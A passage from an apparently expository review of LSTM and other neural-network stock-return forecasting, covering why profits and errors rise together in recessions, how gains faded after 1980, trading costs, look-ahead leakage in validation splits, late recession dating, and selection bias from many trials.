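Economists had found a similar pattern with much simpler models. In *Time-varying short-horizon predictability*, Henkel, Martin and Nardari (2011) studied the G7 countries and found that predictors such as the dividend yield and short-term interest rates seemed to have sizeable short-term forecasting power in contractions but none in expansions. In *Out-of-Sample Equity Premium Prediction*, Rapach, Strauss and Zhou (2010) averaged the forecasts of many single-predictor regressions. The average consistently beat the historical mean return, although the individual regressions did not. Babiak and Baruník cite this work as one possible explanation for their results, because they also average several networks, which makes forecasts less erratic.

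There are several explanations for why returns are more predictable in recessions. In a 2008 draft, Henkel and colleagues argue that companies smooth their dividends and central banks adjust interest rates gradually, so these predictors carry little news in normal times. In recessions there is less smoothing, and the predictors become more informative. They found that the volatility of returns was not the cause. *Business Cycles, Regime Shifts, and Return Predictability*, a theoretical paper from 2023, derives the stronger predictability from investors' fear of a change in the economy's regime, which it treats as a risk for which they demand a higher return.

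Moench and Stein (2025), in *Equity Premium Predictability over the Business Cycle*, found that share returns turn sharply negative just before a recession begins and recover strongly as it continues. A flat yield curve, meaning a term spread near zero, usually precedes this pattern. A model that receives the term spread could therefore learn to leave the market before a recession and return during it, while a network given only recent prices lacks this signal.

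The concentration of return predictability in recessions may depend partly on how researchers separate good states of the market from bad ones. The recession dates in these comparisons are known only afterwards. In *The Aligned Economic Index & the State-Switching Model*, Aarab (2025) defined the state in real time from the slope of the yield curve and found predictable variation in returns in both good and bad states.

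The predictors may also be unreliable in general. Goyal, Welch and Zafirov found that most of the 29 newer predictors they tested failed either in-sample or out of sample. *Forking paths in financial economics* (2024) describes an earlier version of that work as confirming that most methods perform weakly out of sample, and says the wider debate probably cannot be settled. A researcher who divides a predictor's record into recessions and expansions may find that it "worked" in one of them even if it has no lasting value, since with so few recessions a couple of lucky months are enough to produce that result.

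### How error and profit can rise together

A network's errors and profits can both increase in a recession because both depend on the size of market moves. Suppose a trader buys the index when a network predicts a rise and sells it short when the network predicts a fall. If the network is right on a fraction p of days, and its accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the move, the average daily profit is

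profit = (2p − 1) × average size of the daily move

With a daily volatility of 0.8% and normally distributed returns, the average move is about 0.64%, so 52% accuracy yields a profit of 0.04 × 0.64%, or 0.026% a day. In a crisis with a daily volatility of 2%, the average move is 1.6% and the same accuracy yields 0.064% a day, although the squared error of a forecast near zero is more than six times as large.

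Profit can rise even if the network becomes less accurate. At 51% accuracy, the crisis profit is 0.02 × 1.6%, or 0.032% a day, which is still more than in calm markets. But the Sharpe ratio would fall by half, because risk has grown along with the price moves.

The same effect applies to long–short portfolios of stocks. In a crisis, the gap between the best and worst stocks widens, so an equally accurate ranking earns more. This fits Fischer and Krauss's random forest, whose accuracy stayed consistent while its profits jumped in 2008–09. Larger errors in recessions, which Wang and colleagues found for 15 of 21 networks, therefore do not by themselves rule out larger profits.

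Accuracy and profit can even rank networks in opposite orders. For the quarterly investor, Babiak and Baruník's LSTM had the lowest out-of-sample R² of the four networks, at 1.6%, and the highest certainty-equivalent return. The one-layer feedforward network had an R² of 7.1% but a return almost three points lower. (The benchmark for these R² values is the average of the last ten years. Against the average-return forecast used for the benchmark portfolio, the LSTM's R² is only about 0.6%.)

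One month probably explains much of this reversal. All three feedforward networks had the same worst monthly loss, 58%, which suggests that they held the maximum borrowed position in the same crash. Babiak and Baruník note that the LSTM avoided the crash of October 1987. In the 1980s, the one-layer network had a higher Sharpe ratio than the LSTM, but its certainty-equivalent return was only 3.3%, against 10.2% for the LSTM, because one disastrous month sharply lowers that measure. Avoiding one crash is little evidence that the LSTM can predict crashes in general.

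For the yearly investor, the networks' R² values are between 16% and 24%. Campbell and Thompson regarded a monthly R² of 10% as suspiciously high. Babiak and Baruník attribute the high values partly to persistence in the returns they score, which have a correlation of 0.12 with the previous value. But that correlation accounts for an R² of only 0.12², or 1.4%. The scores use 64 months, one per year, so they are a poor guide to the accuracy an investor could expect.

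### Most of the gains are old

In Babiak and Baruník's results by decade, the LSTM's large gains came before 1980. The table again gives certainty-equivalent returns in percent a year.

| Period | Average-return forecast | LSTM | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1955–59 | 5.5 | 15.5 | +10.0 |
| 1960–69 | 4.2 | 14.0 | +9.8 |
| 1970–79 | 3.3 | 20.7 | +17.3 |
| 1980–89 | 9.2 | 10.2 | +1.0 |
| 1990–99 | 8.1 | 9.8 | +1.7 |
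| 2000–09 | 0.0 | 1.7 | +1.7 |
| 2010–18 | 4.2 | 2.1 | −2.2 |

The gains are statistically significant in the first three periods but not in the last four. The 1980s and 2000s had four recessions in total, but gains in those decades were less than two points a year. Earlier recessions, such as that of 1973–75, therefore probably account for much of the recession result, although Babiak and Baruník do not report certainty-equivalent returns for individual recessions. However, their chart of cumulative returns shows that all the networks made steady profits during the 2007–08 financial crisis.

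They respond to the decline by repeating the test with 20 years of training data instead of ten. From February 1969 to December 2018, the LSTM then returned 7.3%, compared with 4.6% for the average-return forecast, a significant difference. In recessions, it returned 17.7%, compared with 1.8%. But the test period includes all of the 1970s, so these results don't show that the gains continued afterwards.

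The decline may have occurred because the predictors lost their predictive power. The dividend yield was among the LSTM's three most important inputs. Babiak and Baruník note that it forecast returns well from 1970 to the mid-1990s but produced large errors from 1995 to 2000 and again in the 2000s.

The profits Fischer and Krauss reported also faded. With a constant $1 invested each day, the LSTM made more than $11 after costs up to 2000, about $4 from 2001 to 2009, and roughly nothing from 2010 to 2015. The random forest lost more than $1 in that last period. The LSTM remained more accurate than the random forest in almost every year after 2010, but the advantage was too small to cover trading costs.

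Fischer and Krauss suggest that competition eroded the profits as professional traders adopted similar methods. The high simulated profits in the 1990s show that prices contained a pattern, but no investor could have earned them with an LSTM at the time. The simulation gives an investor in 1993 a method that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published only in 1997, and training an LSTM on hundreds of stocks became practical only when fast graphics processors arrived in the late 2000s.

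Saly-Kaufmann and colleagues' results are the main counterexample to this decline, because their test starts in 2010. Their plain LSTM did worse in each successive five-year period, but the xLSTM did better. The results exclude trading costs, which matter a great deal for networks that trade so often.

### The pattern behind the stock profits

Fischer and Krauss found that the ten stocks the LSTM ranked highest had fallen by an average of 4.1% over the previous five days, while the ten it ranked lowest had risen by 4.5%. Both groups were more volatile than the average stock. The network had learned short-term reversal, the tendency of stocks to move partly back after a sharp rise or fall. Researchers had described this pattern by 1990, but nobody had programmed it into the network, which received only 240 daily returns.

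A common explanation for reversal is that investors who have to sell quickly push the price too low, and buyers earn the rebound as payment for taking the shares. In a crisis, more investors have to sell quickly, so the rebounds can be larger.

Fischer and Krauss tested a rule with no network to see how much of the LSTM's profit came from reversal. Every day the rule buys the ten stocks with the worst five-day returns and sells short the ten with the best. It earned 0.23% a day before costs and 0.03% after them. The rule's returns accounted for a little over half of the day-to-day variation in the LSTM's returns but only about a third of its average profit, since 0.31 of the 0.46 percentage points remained after allowing for the rule. The LSTM's profit therefore came from more than this simple version of reversal, although a better version might explain more of it.

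Reversal profits are also easy to overstate. A stock has two prices, a higher one for buyers and a lower one for sellers. If the last trade of the day is a sale at the lower price, the stock appears to have fallen slightly, and on average it will appear to rebound by the next day's close. Fischer and Krauss's simulation buys at that closing price, but a real buyer would normally have paid the higher one.

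Babiak and Baruník suspect that a different known pattern explains their networks' monthly profits. Stefan Nagel showed that a related complex model in effect followed recent market trends and took smaller positions when volatility was high. Babiak and Baruník think their LSTM may do something similar, but they did not test this.

### Trading costs and short-sale limits

Fischer and Krauss deduct 0.05% of the amount traded for each purchase or sale. Their portfolio replaces all its positions every day, which takes four trades: buying and later selling the long positions, and selling and later buying back the short ones. These costs total 0.20% a day, or about 50% of the invested capital over a year. If each trade cost 0.115%, the LSTM's average profit would be zero.

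Fischer and Krauss keep their assumed trading cost at 0.05% throughout the 2008–09 crisis, but point out that real costs rise at such times. The gap between buying and selling prices widens, and lenders charge more for shares that are hard to borrow. Regulators may also ban short selling, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission did for about 800 financial stocks for nearly three weeks from 19 September 2008. Fischer and Krauss's LSTM held unusually many financial stocks in 2008 and 2009, so the ban could have blocked some of its trades. Short positions supplied 0.17 of the 0.46 percentage points of daily profit. They also protected the portfolio from falls in the whole market, and an investor who could not sell short would have lost that protection during a crash.

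Trading costs can determine whether the network in the example above profits in a crisis. If it changes direction on half of all days, and each change takes two trades, it averages one trade a day. At 0.05% per trade, its 0.026% profit in calm markets becomes a loss, while its 0.064% profit in the crisis shrinks to 0.014%. If the crisis also doubles the cost of trading, the network loses money there too.

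Babiak and Baruník's strategy is much less exposed to trading costs because it trades only once a quarter. At a cost of 0.5% of the amount traded, the LSTM's certainty-equivalent return fell from 10.0% to 7.9%, still well above the benchmark's 4.7%. Selling an index short is also easier than borrowing individual stocks to sell, because investors can use futures. In a separate test without trading costs, the LSTM's certainty-equivalent return was 7.8% when the investor could neither borrow nor sell short, but Babiak and Baruník do not report the recession results under these limits. An investor who cannot sell short can do no better than hold Treasury bills while shares fall, so much of the 26.8% return in recessions may depend on short positions.

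Saly-Kaufmann and colleagues put the typical cost of trading futures at 0.01% or less. The table shows the cost per trade at which each model's profit would disappear (its annual return divided by the amount it trades in a year), and what remains after subtracting 0.01%.

| Model | Annual return before costs | Break-even cost per trade | Annual return after 0.01% costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with input selection | 24.0% | 0.025% | 14.3% |
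| xLSTM | 17.9% | 0.037% | 13.1% |
| Plain LSTM | 14.8% | 0.016% | 5.3% |
| Simple linear model | 7.7% | 0.022% | 4.2% |

Typical trading costs shrink the plain LSTM's advantage over the linear model from about seven percentage points to one. If costs doubled to 0.02%, the plain LSTM would lose about 4% a year. The xLSTM trades half as much as the LSTM with input selection, so it becomes the more profitable of the two once costs exceed about 0.013%. Saly-Kaufmann and colleagues write that the ranking of the leading models hardly changes at costs of up to 0.05%, but this is inconsistent with their own turnover figures.

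Profit also varies widely between markets. Lumber, milk and oats, three of the 65 markets, account for about a fifth of the gross profit of the LSTM with input selection and a third of the xLSTM's. Few people trade these contracts, so trading costs are high and a large investor could not buy or sell much without moving the price.

Trading costs can erase a small advantage. In *S&P-500 vs. Nasdaq-100 price movement prediction with LSTM*, Zhang and Pinsky (2025) used an LSTM to decide each day whether to hold an index or cash. They tried nine combinations of training length and trading hours on each index. Five beat buying and holding the technology-heavy Nasdaq-100, but only one beat buying and holding the S&P 500. That one turned $100 into $434 by June 2024, compared with $379 for buying and holding, an advantage of about half a percentage point a year. Eleven extra trades a year at 0.05%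 each would cancel that advantage.

### Why the results differ from the negative ones

The profitable studies and the negative ones differ in almost every part of their design.

| Study | Forecast or decision | Main inputs | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babiak and Baruník | Monthly index return | Twelve economic and market predictors | Every quarter |
| Fischer and Krauss | Next-day rank of each stock | 240 daily returns | About once a year |
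| Saly-Kaufmann and colleagues | Daily position in 65 markets | Past returns and trends | Every five years |
| Wang and colleagues | Next-day index level | Index and four market factors | Once per test recession |
| Sitaula and Opitz | Next-day index level | Index, economic data and technical indicators | None during the test |

The prediction target is probably an important difference. Predicting returns or rankings avoids the problem of index levels rising beyond the range of the training data. Ranking stocks also removes the movement of the whole market, and 500 stocks give far more training examples than one index.

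Some of the results could differ only because the studies use different forecast horizons. If the expected return changes slowly, it accumulates from day to day while much of the noise cancels out, so R² grows roughly in proportion to the number of days. The monthly R² of 0.43% that Campbell and Thompson reported for one of their better predictors then corresponds to a daily R² of only about 0.02%. A test as long as Sitaula and Opitz's needs a daily R² of 1.6% for an even chance of a significant result, so it could easily fail to detect a predictor that is valuable to a monthly investor.

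The choice of inputs matters if warnings of a recession come from the economy and not from recent prices. Babiak and Baruník gave their network the term spread, while Wang and colleagues gave theirs at most the short-term interest rate in their main tests. But economic inputs aren't sufficient, since Sitaula and Opitz included several and still failed to beat persistence.

Frequent retraining lets a network learn from a recession while it is still happening. Outside the neural-network studies, *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (2025) describes ATOMS, a method that adapts the length of its training window. On 17 industry portfolios, its largest loss in the 2007–09 financial crisis was 16.3%, compared with 46.9% for holding equal amounts of each industry. ATOMS could also sell short, however, so its smaller loss can't be credited to adaptation alone. Retraining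 can't fully explain the recurrent networks' results either, because Fischer and Krauss retrained their LSTM and random forest on the same schedule, and the random forest gained far more from the crisis.

None of these studies changed the target, horizon, inputs and retraining one at a time. Comparisons with simpler models on the same task give some idea of how much the network itself contributes, but the results differ. In Fischer and Krauss's test, logistic regression earned more than half as much as the LSTM before costs, so the choice of task explains much of the profit. In Babiak and Baruník's main test, linear regressions on the same predictors did worse than the average-return forecast, and only the neural networks did better.

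## How the data are split, and how the future leaks in

A researcher who simulates a 2008 forecast today already has the data for 2009, which a forecaster in 2008 did not. Leakage occurs when information from the test period reaches the network or its designer before the test. It is usually accidental, and it makes the network seem to forecast better than it does. How much can leak depends largely on how the researcher divides the timeline into training and test data.

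### Five ways to divide a timeline

A random split assigns each window to training or testing by chance, typically with 80% going to training. This works well for unrelated examples, such as photographs, but with market data the test score measures how well a network fills in missing days from a period it has mostly seen.

Sitaula and Opitz used a single chronological split, training the network on the earlier part of the data and testing it on the later part. With this method, the network learns only from data that precede the test period, as a real forecaster must, but the test produces only one result from one stretch of history.

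In k-fold cross-validation, the researcher divides the data into k equal parts, called folds, and trains k networks. Each network is tested on a different fold and trained on the rest, so every day serves as test data once. The folds can be made up of randomly chosen days or contiguous blocks of time.

A walk-forward test repeats the chronological split at later and later dates. With an expanding window, each network trains on all the data before its test period. With a rolling window, the oldest data drop out as new data come in. *LSTM-ARIMA as a Hybrid Approach in Algorithmic Investment Strategies* (2024) uses a rolling window of 1,000 training days and 250 validation days, followed by 250 test days.

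Purged cross-validation with an embargo uses contiguous folds and deletes the training windows closest to the test fold. Marcos López de Prado popularised it in a 2018 textbook on machine learning in finance.

| Split | What it estimates | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Accuracy on missing days from a familiar period | Any change in the market after training |
| Single chronological | Accuracy over one later period | How much the result depends on that period |
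| k-fold, contiguous | Accuracy in each period after training on all the others | Leaks at the edges of folds; later data in training |
| Walk-forward | Accuracy of a forecaster who retrains regularly | How early networks would have done with more data |
| Purged k-fold with embargo | The same as k-fold, with smaller leaks at the edges | Later data in training |

No scheme has every advantage. Li (2026), in *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation*, proves that every way of splitting a time series obeys

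α + β ≤ 1 + Λ

Here α is the share of the data in the smallest training set, β is the share that is tested, and Λ is the largest share of the data that any network trains on from after the start of its own test period. If training always comes before testing, Λ is zero, so α and β can add up to at most 1. Testing 80% of a 20-year history this way leaves at most four years for training the first network.

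Five-fold cross-validation trains each network on 80% of the data, and the five networks together are tested on all of it, so α + β is 1.8. The drawback is a Λ of 0.8, because the network tested on the first fold is trained on the other four, all of which come later.

Expanding walk-forward tests reach the limit of α + β = 1, which no scheme that respects time order can exceed. But their early networks train on less data than the final network an investor would use. If ten equal test blocks cover the second half of the history, the networks train on an average of 72.5% of the data. A walk-forward test therefore tends to understate the final network's accuracy if the market doesn't change.

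### Windows that share 239 days

Suppose each example is a window of 240 daily returns, as in Fischer and Krauss's study, and the target is the next day's return. The window that ends on Tuesday shares 239 of its 240 days with the window that ends on Monday. If a random split puts 80% of the windows in the training set, about 96% of test windows overlap this much with at least one training window.

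Whether the network can exploit having seen a test window's neighbour in training depends on the target. If the target is the next day's return, Monday's window is paired with Tuesday's return and Tuesday's window with Wednesday's. When returns are independent, a network that copies the neighbour's target gains nothing, and its squared error is on average twice that of a zero forecast.

Price levels are different because neighbouring prices are close together. Suppose the training data contain Monday's and Wednesday's closing prices as targets, and the test target is Tuesday's. If prices follow a random walk, the average of the two prices has an error of 1/√2 times the typical daily move. On Sitaula and Opitz's data, this error would be about 38 points, compared with 53 for persistence. A network that had memorised its training examples could approach this figure without any ability to forecast.

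Targets that cover several days make the problem much worse. If the target is the return over the next 20 days, neighbouring targets share 19 of those days. For independent returns, the correlation between two targets d days apart is

(20 − d) ÷ 20

so it is 0.95 for immediate neighbours. A network that copied its neighbour's target would have an R² of 90% on pure noise.

Li tested this on 3,000 days of unpredictable simulated returns. The target was the sum of the next 20 returns, and the inputs were four moving averages of past returns. For each forecast, the model copied the target of the training day with the most similar inputs. The table shows the average correlation between forecasts and outcomes over eight simulations, where the true correlation is zero.

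| Split | Correlation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Random 5-fold | 0.318 | 0.012 |
| Contiguous 5-fold | 0.004 | 0.012 |
| Purged 5-fold | 0.000 | 0.012 |
| Walk-forward | 0.017 | 0.015 |
| Last 20% of the data | 0.044 | 0.028 |

Random and contiguous folds use the same amount of later data, but only random folds place it right next to almost every test day. The leak therefore depends mainly on how close the training days are to the test days. When Li removed all training days within four days of each test day, the false correlation fell from 0.34 to 0.07, and it disappeared with a gap of 14 days.

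The moving averages change slowly, so neighbouring days have similar inputs and the model can match them. The overlap is somewhat harder to detect in raw daily returns, because each return moves one place along the window from one day to the next. A recurrent network may still detect it, because its state summarises almost the same 240 days on neighbouring days.

Pooling many stocks can also leak information about the test data into training. A random split can put one bank's window in the training set and another bank's window for the same day in the test set. Bank shares tend to move together, so the first window contains information about the second. Researchers who pool stocks should therefore split by date, so that the windows of all stocks for a given day are in the same set.

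### Purging and the embargo

Purging deletes every training example whose target period overlaps a target period in the test fold. With 20-day targets, it removes 19 examples on each side of the fold. The last remaining example before the fold has a target period that ends just as the first test target period begins.

The embargo is an additional gap after the test fold. With 240-day inputs, the days the network had to forecast keep appearing in training inputs for almost a year afterwards. Removing every such input means deleting 259 examples after the fold, including the 19 already purged there. Together with the 19 deleted before the fold, this removes 278 of about 2,016 training examples, or 14%, in five-fold cross-validation on ten years of data.

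The inputs need no similar gap before the fold. A real forecaster's first input window also overlaps the training data, so the overlap gives the network no unfair advantage.

Most researchers use much shorter gaps. *Learning Financial Networks with High-frequency Trade Data* (2022) removes five days on each side of the test fold. Li recommends a gap as long as the target period plus two or three times the period over which the data stay correlated. Volatility stays correlated for a long time, so a gap long enough for forecasting returns may be too short for forecasting volatility.

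In Li's simulation, purging barely changed the result because contiguous folds had already removed most of the leak. Each fold had 600 days, and only the days near its edges were close to training days. Purging matters more when folds are short or targets cover long periods.

### Scaling, smoothing and bidirectional networks

Information can also leak before the researcher splits the data, often through standardising. Suppose nine calm years have a daily volatility of 0.8% and a final crisis year has 2%. A 6% fall in one day becomes −7.5 if the researcher divides by the volatility of the calm years, but only −6.1 with the volatility of all ten years. The second figure makes the crisis look less extreme than it would have looked to a forecaster at the time.

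The effect can be larger for price levels. Researchers often rescale prices so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. The S&P 500 ranged from 677 points in 2009 to about 4,500 at the start of Sitaula and Opitz's test, then rose above 6,000. Scaling with a maximum of 6,000 would put the highest training price at 0.72 and the later highs at about 1. If the maximum came from the training data alone, the test prices would rise well above 1, and the network would have to handle values outside its training range, as it would in real use.

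Smoothing can leak the price the network is meant to predict. If one input is the average of yesterday's, today's and tomorrow's closes, and the network also receives the first two, it can calculate tomorrow's close exactly by multiplying the average by three and subtracting the other two prices. Wavelet denoising of a whole series also mixes later prices into earlier values, though the leak is harder to see. A safe filter uses only the prices available on each day, but it responds more slowly to changes.

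A bidirectional LSTM can safely process one window at a time and forecast a day after that window, but it leaks future data if the researcher feeds it the entire series and takes a forecast at each day. The backward layer starts at the end of the series, so by the time it reaches a given day it has already processed the return that the network is supposed to forecast.

### Companies and statistics from the future

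A list of today's S&P 500 members leaves out companies that have since collapsed or shrunk. This omission especially inflates the measured returns of a network that buys stocks after sharp falls, as Fischer and Krauss's LSTM did. Suppose the network buys 100 such stocks, of which 98 rebound by 1% and two lose 60% and later drop out of the index. The true average return is −0.22%, but a researcher who uses today's members counts only the 98 gains and measures a return of 1%. More companies fail in this way during crises, so the error is largest in the periods of interest here.

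In *A comparison of machine learning model validation schemes for non-stationary time series*, Schnaubelt (2019) draws stocks from the members of a stock index on the first day of each sample, so later changes in membership don't affect which stocks are chosen.

Economic data create a different problem because statistical agencies publish them late and revise them afterwards. In the estimates reviewed in NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement December 1, 2008* (2008), gross domestic product fell slightly in the last quarter of 2007, rose in the next two quarters and fell slightly in the third quarter of 2008. The committee found that the output estimates then available did not "speak clearly" about when the economy had peaked before the recession. A network trained on later revisions uses figures that forecasters did not have in 2008.

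Economic data can be revised years later. In September 2024, the economist Jeffrey Frankel, a former member of the committee, wrote that revised official figures confirmed there had been no recession in 2022. Researchers can keep later revisions out of their data by using ALFRED, a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis database that stores economic data as they stood on specific past dates.

### Recession dates that arrive late

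A researcher who gives a network a recession indicator, or uses one to switch between two networks, needs to know when each recession was officially announced. The table combines dates from Frankel's *Official BCDC Announcements* with dates from the NBER's own announcements.

| Turning point | Announcement | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Recession began, March 2001 | 26 November 2001 | 8 months |
| Recession ended, November 2001 | 17 July 2003 | 20 months |
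| Recession began, December 2007 | 1 December 2008 | 12 months |
| Recession ended, June 2009 | 20 September 2010 | 15 months |
| Recession began, February 2020 | 8 June 2020 | 4 months |

NBER announced the 2001 recession in its last month. Its *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement June 8, 2020* (2020) came after the pandemic recession had ended, although the committee did not yet know that. A rule that switched to a recession network only once NBER had announced a recession would have used that network for almost none of either recession, and would have kept using it for more than a year after the 2001 recession ended.

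The official chronology can also be wrong about the present. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement January 7, 2008* (2008) still showed the expansion that began in November 2001 as ongoing, but the committee later dated its peak to December 2007.

Forecasters had other evidence, including falling share prices and rising unemployment, and a fair simulation can use it to estimate the regime on each day. But if a researcher labels days as calm or crisis using a statistical model fitted to the whole history, the labels also contain information from later days.

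### An LSTM result that looks too good

Some leaks can be detected from the size of the result. In *Nonlinear and Heavy-Tailed Predictability in Transition-Energy Financial Markets*, Gnandi, Pokou and Sadefo Kamdem (2026) forecast the daily returns of six exchange-traded funds by fitting a linear model and then training an LSTM to predict its errors. They describe an expanding walk-forward test of 999 days that uses no information from the future.

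For the fund that tracks the S&P 500, the standard linear model had a root mean squared error of 1.44% and the combined model had 0.93%, so the combined model's mean squared error was 58% lower. Over the 104 test days that Gnandi and colleagues assign to the COVID crisis, it was 65% lower, and they conclude that predictability increases under stress.

These gains are far too large to be plausible. Campbell and Thompson considered even a monthly R² of 10% suspicious, and daily returns are harder to predict. The linear model's error was probably close to the volatility of returns, as is usual for daily data. In that case, an R² of 58% implies a correlation of about 0.76 between forecasts and returns. If returns were normally distributed, the model would predict the direction correctly on about 78% of days. Buying or short selling the fund on the model's signals would have produced an annual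 Sharpe ratio of about 12 before costs, twice that of Fischer and Krauss's LSTM.

The most likely explanation is a leak or a programming error. For example, if the inputs were misaligned by one day, the LSTM would receive the error it was supposed to predict. The published method rules this out, but only the code could confirm that the method was implemented as described. The paper also reports identical Diebold–Mariano statistics for two pairs of different models on all six funds, so at least one of its tables contains a mistake.

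Two checks can catch many of these leaks. In a walk-forward test, the researcher can replace all the data after a chosen date with random numbers and run the whole procedure again with the same random starting weights. Forecasts made up to that date should not change. The researcher can also run the procedure on simulated random walks, where any consistent skill must come from a leak. Neither check would detect revised economic data or a list of stocks chosen with hindsight.

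### Which split best predicts later accuracy

Researchers can compare splitting schemes by setting aside the last part of a series. They use each scheme to estimate a model's error from the earlier data, then compare the estimates with the model's error on the part they set aside.

Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018), in *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series*, show that standard k-fold cross-validation is valid under restrictive conditions: the model must be purely autoregressive, meaning it forecasts a series only from its own past values, and its forecast errors must be uncorrelated. This holds for much the same reason as in the example with one-day returns, because if the inputs capture everything predictable, the rest of each target is new noise, and neighbouring targets give no information about it.

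Their result also assumes that the process is stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour does not change over time. A regime shift violates that assumption, and overlapping targets produce correlated errors. The result is therefore little help in judging how a network will do in the next recession.

*Evaluating time series forecasting models* (Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič, 2019) compared 11 schemes for estimating forecast error on 62 real series from various fields, half of them stationary. Ordinary random k-fold gave the best estimates on average for the stationary series but was among the worst for the others. For the non-stationary series, the best scheme was a repeated chronological split, which picks ten random dates, trains on the stretch before each one and tests on the stretch after it.

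They also found that cross-validation tended to underestimate the error on later data, while schemes that kept the time order tended to overestimate it. Overestimating the error usually costs an investor less than underestimating it.

Schnaubelt's comparison of validation schemes is the most relevant evidence for stock forecasting. He used S&P 500 stocks from 1990 to 2015 and the same above-or-below-median target as Fischer and Krauss. In each of 1,000 repetitions, he drew about five years of data and 250 stocks, estimated the error from the first 80% of the usable days, and compared this estimate with the actual error on the last 20%. Random cross-validation gave the worst estimates, and schemes that kept the time order gave the best.

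The difference was around 10% of the overall error estimate. At an error rate close to 50%, that is about five percentage points, more than the 4.3 points by which Fischer and Krauss's best picks beat a coin toss. The wrong split could therefore make a model appear to have an advantage of that size when it has none.

Schnaubelt also simulated series whose behaviour changed gradually. Cross-validation was the most accurate when there was no change, but its error rose fastest as the changes grew, until schemes that kept the time order were more accurate. With very strong changes, a single test on the most recent data gave the steadiest estimates.

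In a 2024 study using an artificial market, Arian, Norouzi Mobarekeh and Seco favoured combinatorial purged cross-validation, which tests many combinations of folds. *Interpretable Hypothesis-Driven Trading* (2025) reports that this method was better at limiting overfitting, but still describes walk-forward testing as the industry standard for realistic simulation.

These findings are compatible, because guarding against lucky results is a different task from predicting accuracy in a changed market. An artificial market also contains only the regimes its designers put into it, whereas the next real crisis may be unlike any of them. Neither Schnaubelt nor Cerqueira and colleagues tested recurrent networks, and a five-year sample seldom contains more than one recession. Their results support splitting the data in time order when markets drift, but provide little evidence about sudden shifts.

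### Training on data from after the test

The main objection to cross-validation is that it can train a model on data from after the test period, which would not be available in practice. *Learning Financial Networks with High-frequency Trade Data* acknowledges that its purged folds sometimes do this, and therefore repeats some of its analysis with a chronological split.

An embargo does not resolve this objection. Suppose the coefficient that links an input to the next return shrinks as traders exploit a pattern, from 0.10 in the first decade to 0.05 in the second and zero in the third. A model trained on the first and third decades estimates the average, 0.05, which is correct for the second. A real forecaster at the end of the first decade would have used 0.10, twice the true value for the second decade, and would have done no better in that decade than someone who always predicted zero.

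Cross-validation therefore measures skill that no one could have used at the time. Even a year-long gap between the training and test data would not change this. According to Li, such a test shows whether a model could have fitted an era, not whether anyone could have made money in it.

Defenders of cross-validation reply that a walk-forward test follows a single historical path, which is very little evidence. A walk-forward test on US data that starts in 2000 covers only three recessions. A strategy could do well because its networks happened to have suitable training data before each recession.

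Combinatorial purged cross-validation addresses this by holding out several folds at a time. *Hopfield Networks for Asset Allocation* (2024), which tests neural networks for dividing money among assets, uses ten folds and holds out eight at a time. There are 45 ways to choose eight folds from ten, and each fold is in the test set in 36 of them, so the results can be joined into 36 complete paths through the history, each combining forecasts from different networks. The study uses a purge and an embargo of 21 days each. *skfolio* (2025), a free software library, offers both this method and walk-forward testing.

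The spread of results across the 36 paths shows how much a strategy depends on the years it was trained on, which a single walk-forward test can't show. But all 36 paths cover the same years and recessions, so if the networks do well in 2008 on every path, that is still evidence from only one crisis.

With long input windows, this method also discards a lot of training data. Ten folds over ten years have about 252 days each. Removing all the shared inputs means dropping the 259 days after every test fold, so any training fold that follows a test fold would be lost.

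### Testing one recession at a time

The split also determines whether a network learns anything about recessions. The rolling window in *LSTM-ARIMA as a Hybrid Approach in Algorithmic Investment Strategies* covers 1,250 trading days, including validation, while the average postwar US expansion lasted about 1,350. By the end of an average expansion, the window therefore contains no days from the previous recession.

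Fischer and Krauss trained on only 750 days at a time, so their network for early 2008 had learned from data covering roughly 2005 to 2007, an unbroken expansion. An expanding window would have kept the 2001 recession in the training data, but the recession's share of that data would have shrunk every year.

The test period, like the training period, has to contain a recession. Poudel showed that a market's behaviour in a crisis cannot be learned from calm training data, and Li proves a similar limit for test data. Suppose two possible markets are identical on all the tested days, none of which fall in a recession, but a network's error rate in recessions is 45% in one market and 55% in the other. The test gives the same estimate of that rate in both markets, so the estimate will be at least five percentage points off in one of them.

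A researcher can test generalisation directly by leaving out one recession at a time. With data from 1969 to 2020, which contain eight recessions, the researcher would train a network on everything except the 1973–75 recession, test it on that recession, and repeat the process for the other seven. Each network would learn from up to seven recessions, whereas Wang and colleagues' networks learned from at most one. The researcher must also choose the settings and stopping point without using the recession left out.

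With 240-day inputs and one-day targets, a full embargo removes the first 240 trading days after a recession, which include most of the early recovery. Only twelve months separated the 1980 recession from the next, so the embargo would remove nearly the whole expansion between them. Leaving out both recessions together makes more sense, and reduces the number of tests to seven.

The same design can include two checks described earlier. The first is to test networks on held-out days from a recession whose other days were used for training, to detect overfitting. The second is to train networks without any recession data, to see whether those data help.

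Leaving out one recession at a time still trains most networks on data from after the recession they are tested on, so it cannot estimate what an investor would have earned. That requires a walk-forward test, which trains only on earlier data. If a network does well when one recession is left out but badly in the walk-forward test, recessions may have enough in common to learn from, but too few had happened by the time of the forecast. Or the market may have changed over time, and the network did well only when its training data included later years.

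## Choosing the best of many trials, and what later data show

A chronological split without leaks is a fair test of one network. It is not fair if a researcher tests many networks on the same out-of-sample data and reports the best one, because part of that network's lead is luck. This applies to the best of Sitaula and Opitz's 180 one-layer networks. Suppose 20 networks have no skill, and each has a 5% chance of passing a significance test. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

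In *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) compare unreported trials to an old fraud. A swindler emails half of a long list of people that the market will rise next month and tells the other half that it will fall. He repeats this each month with only the people who received the correct forecast. If he starts with 1,024 people, one of them will receive ten correct forecasts in a row.

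Market researchers can't easily avoid the problem by collecting more data. White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, points out that a time series usually has only one history, so researchers keep reusing it. Someone who designs a network today also knows that shares crashed in 2008 and 2020, and may choose inputs that would have helped predict those crashes, even without looking at the test data.

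### The expected best of N trials without skill

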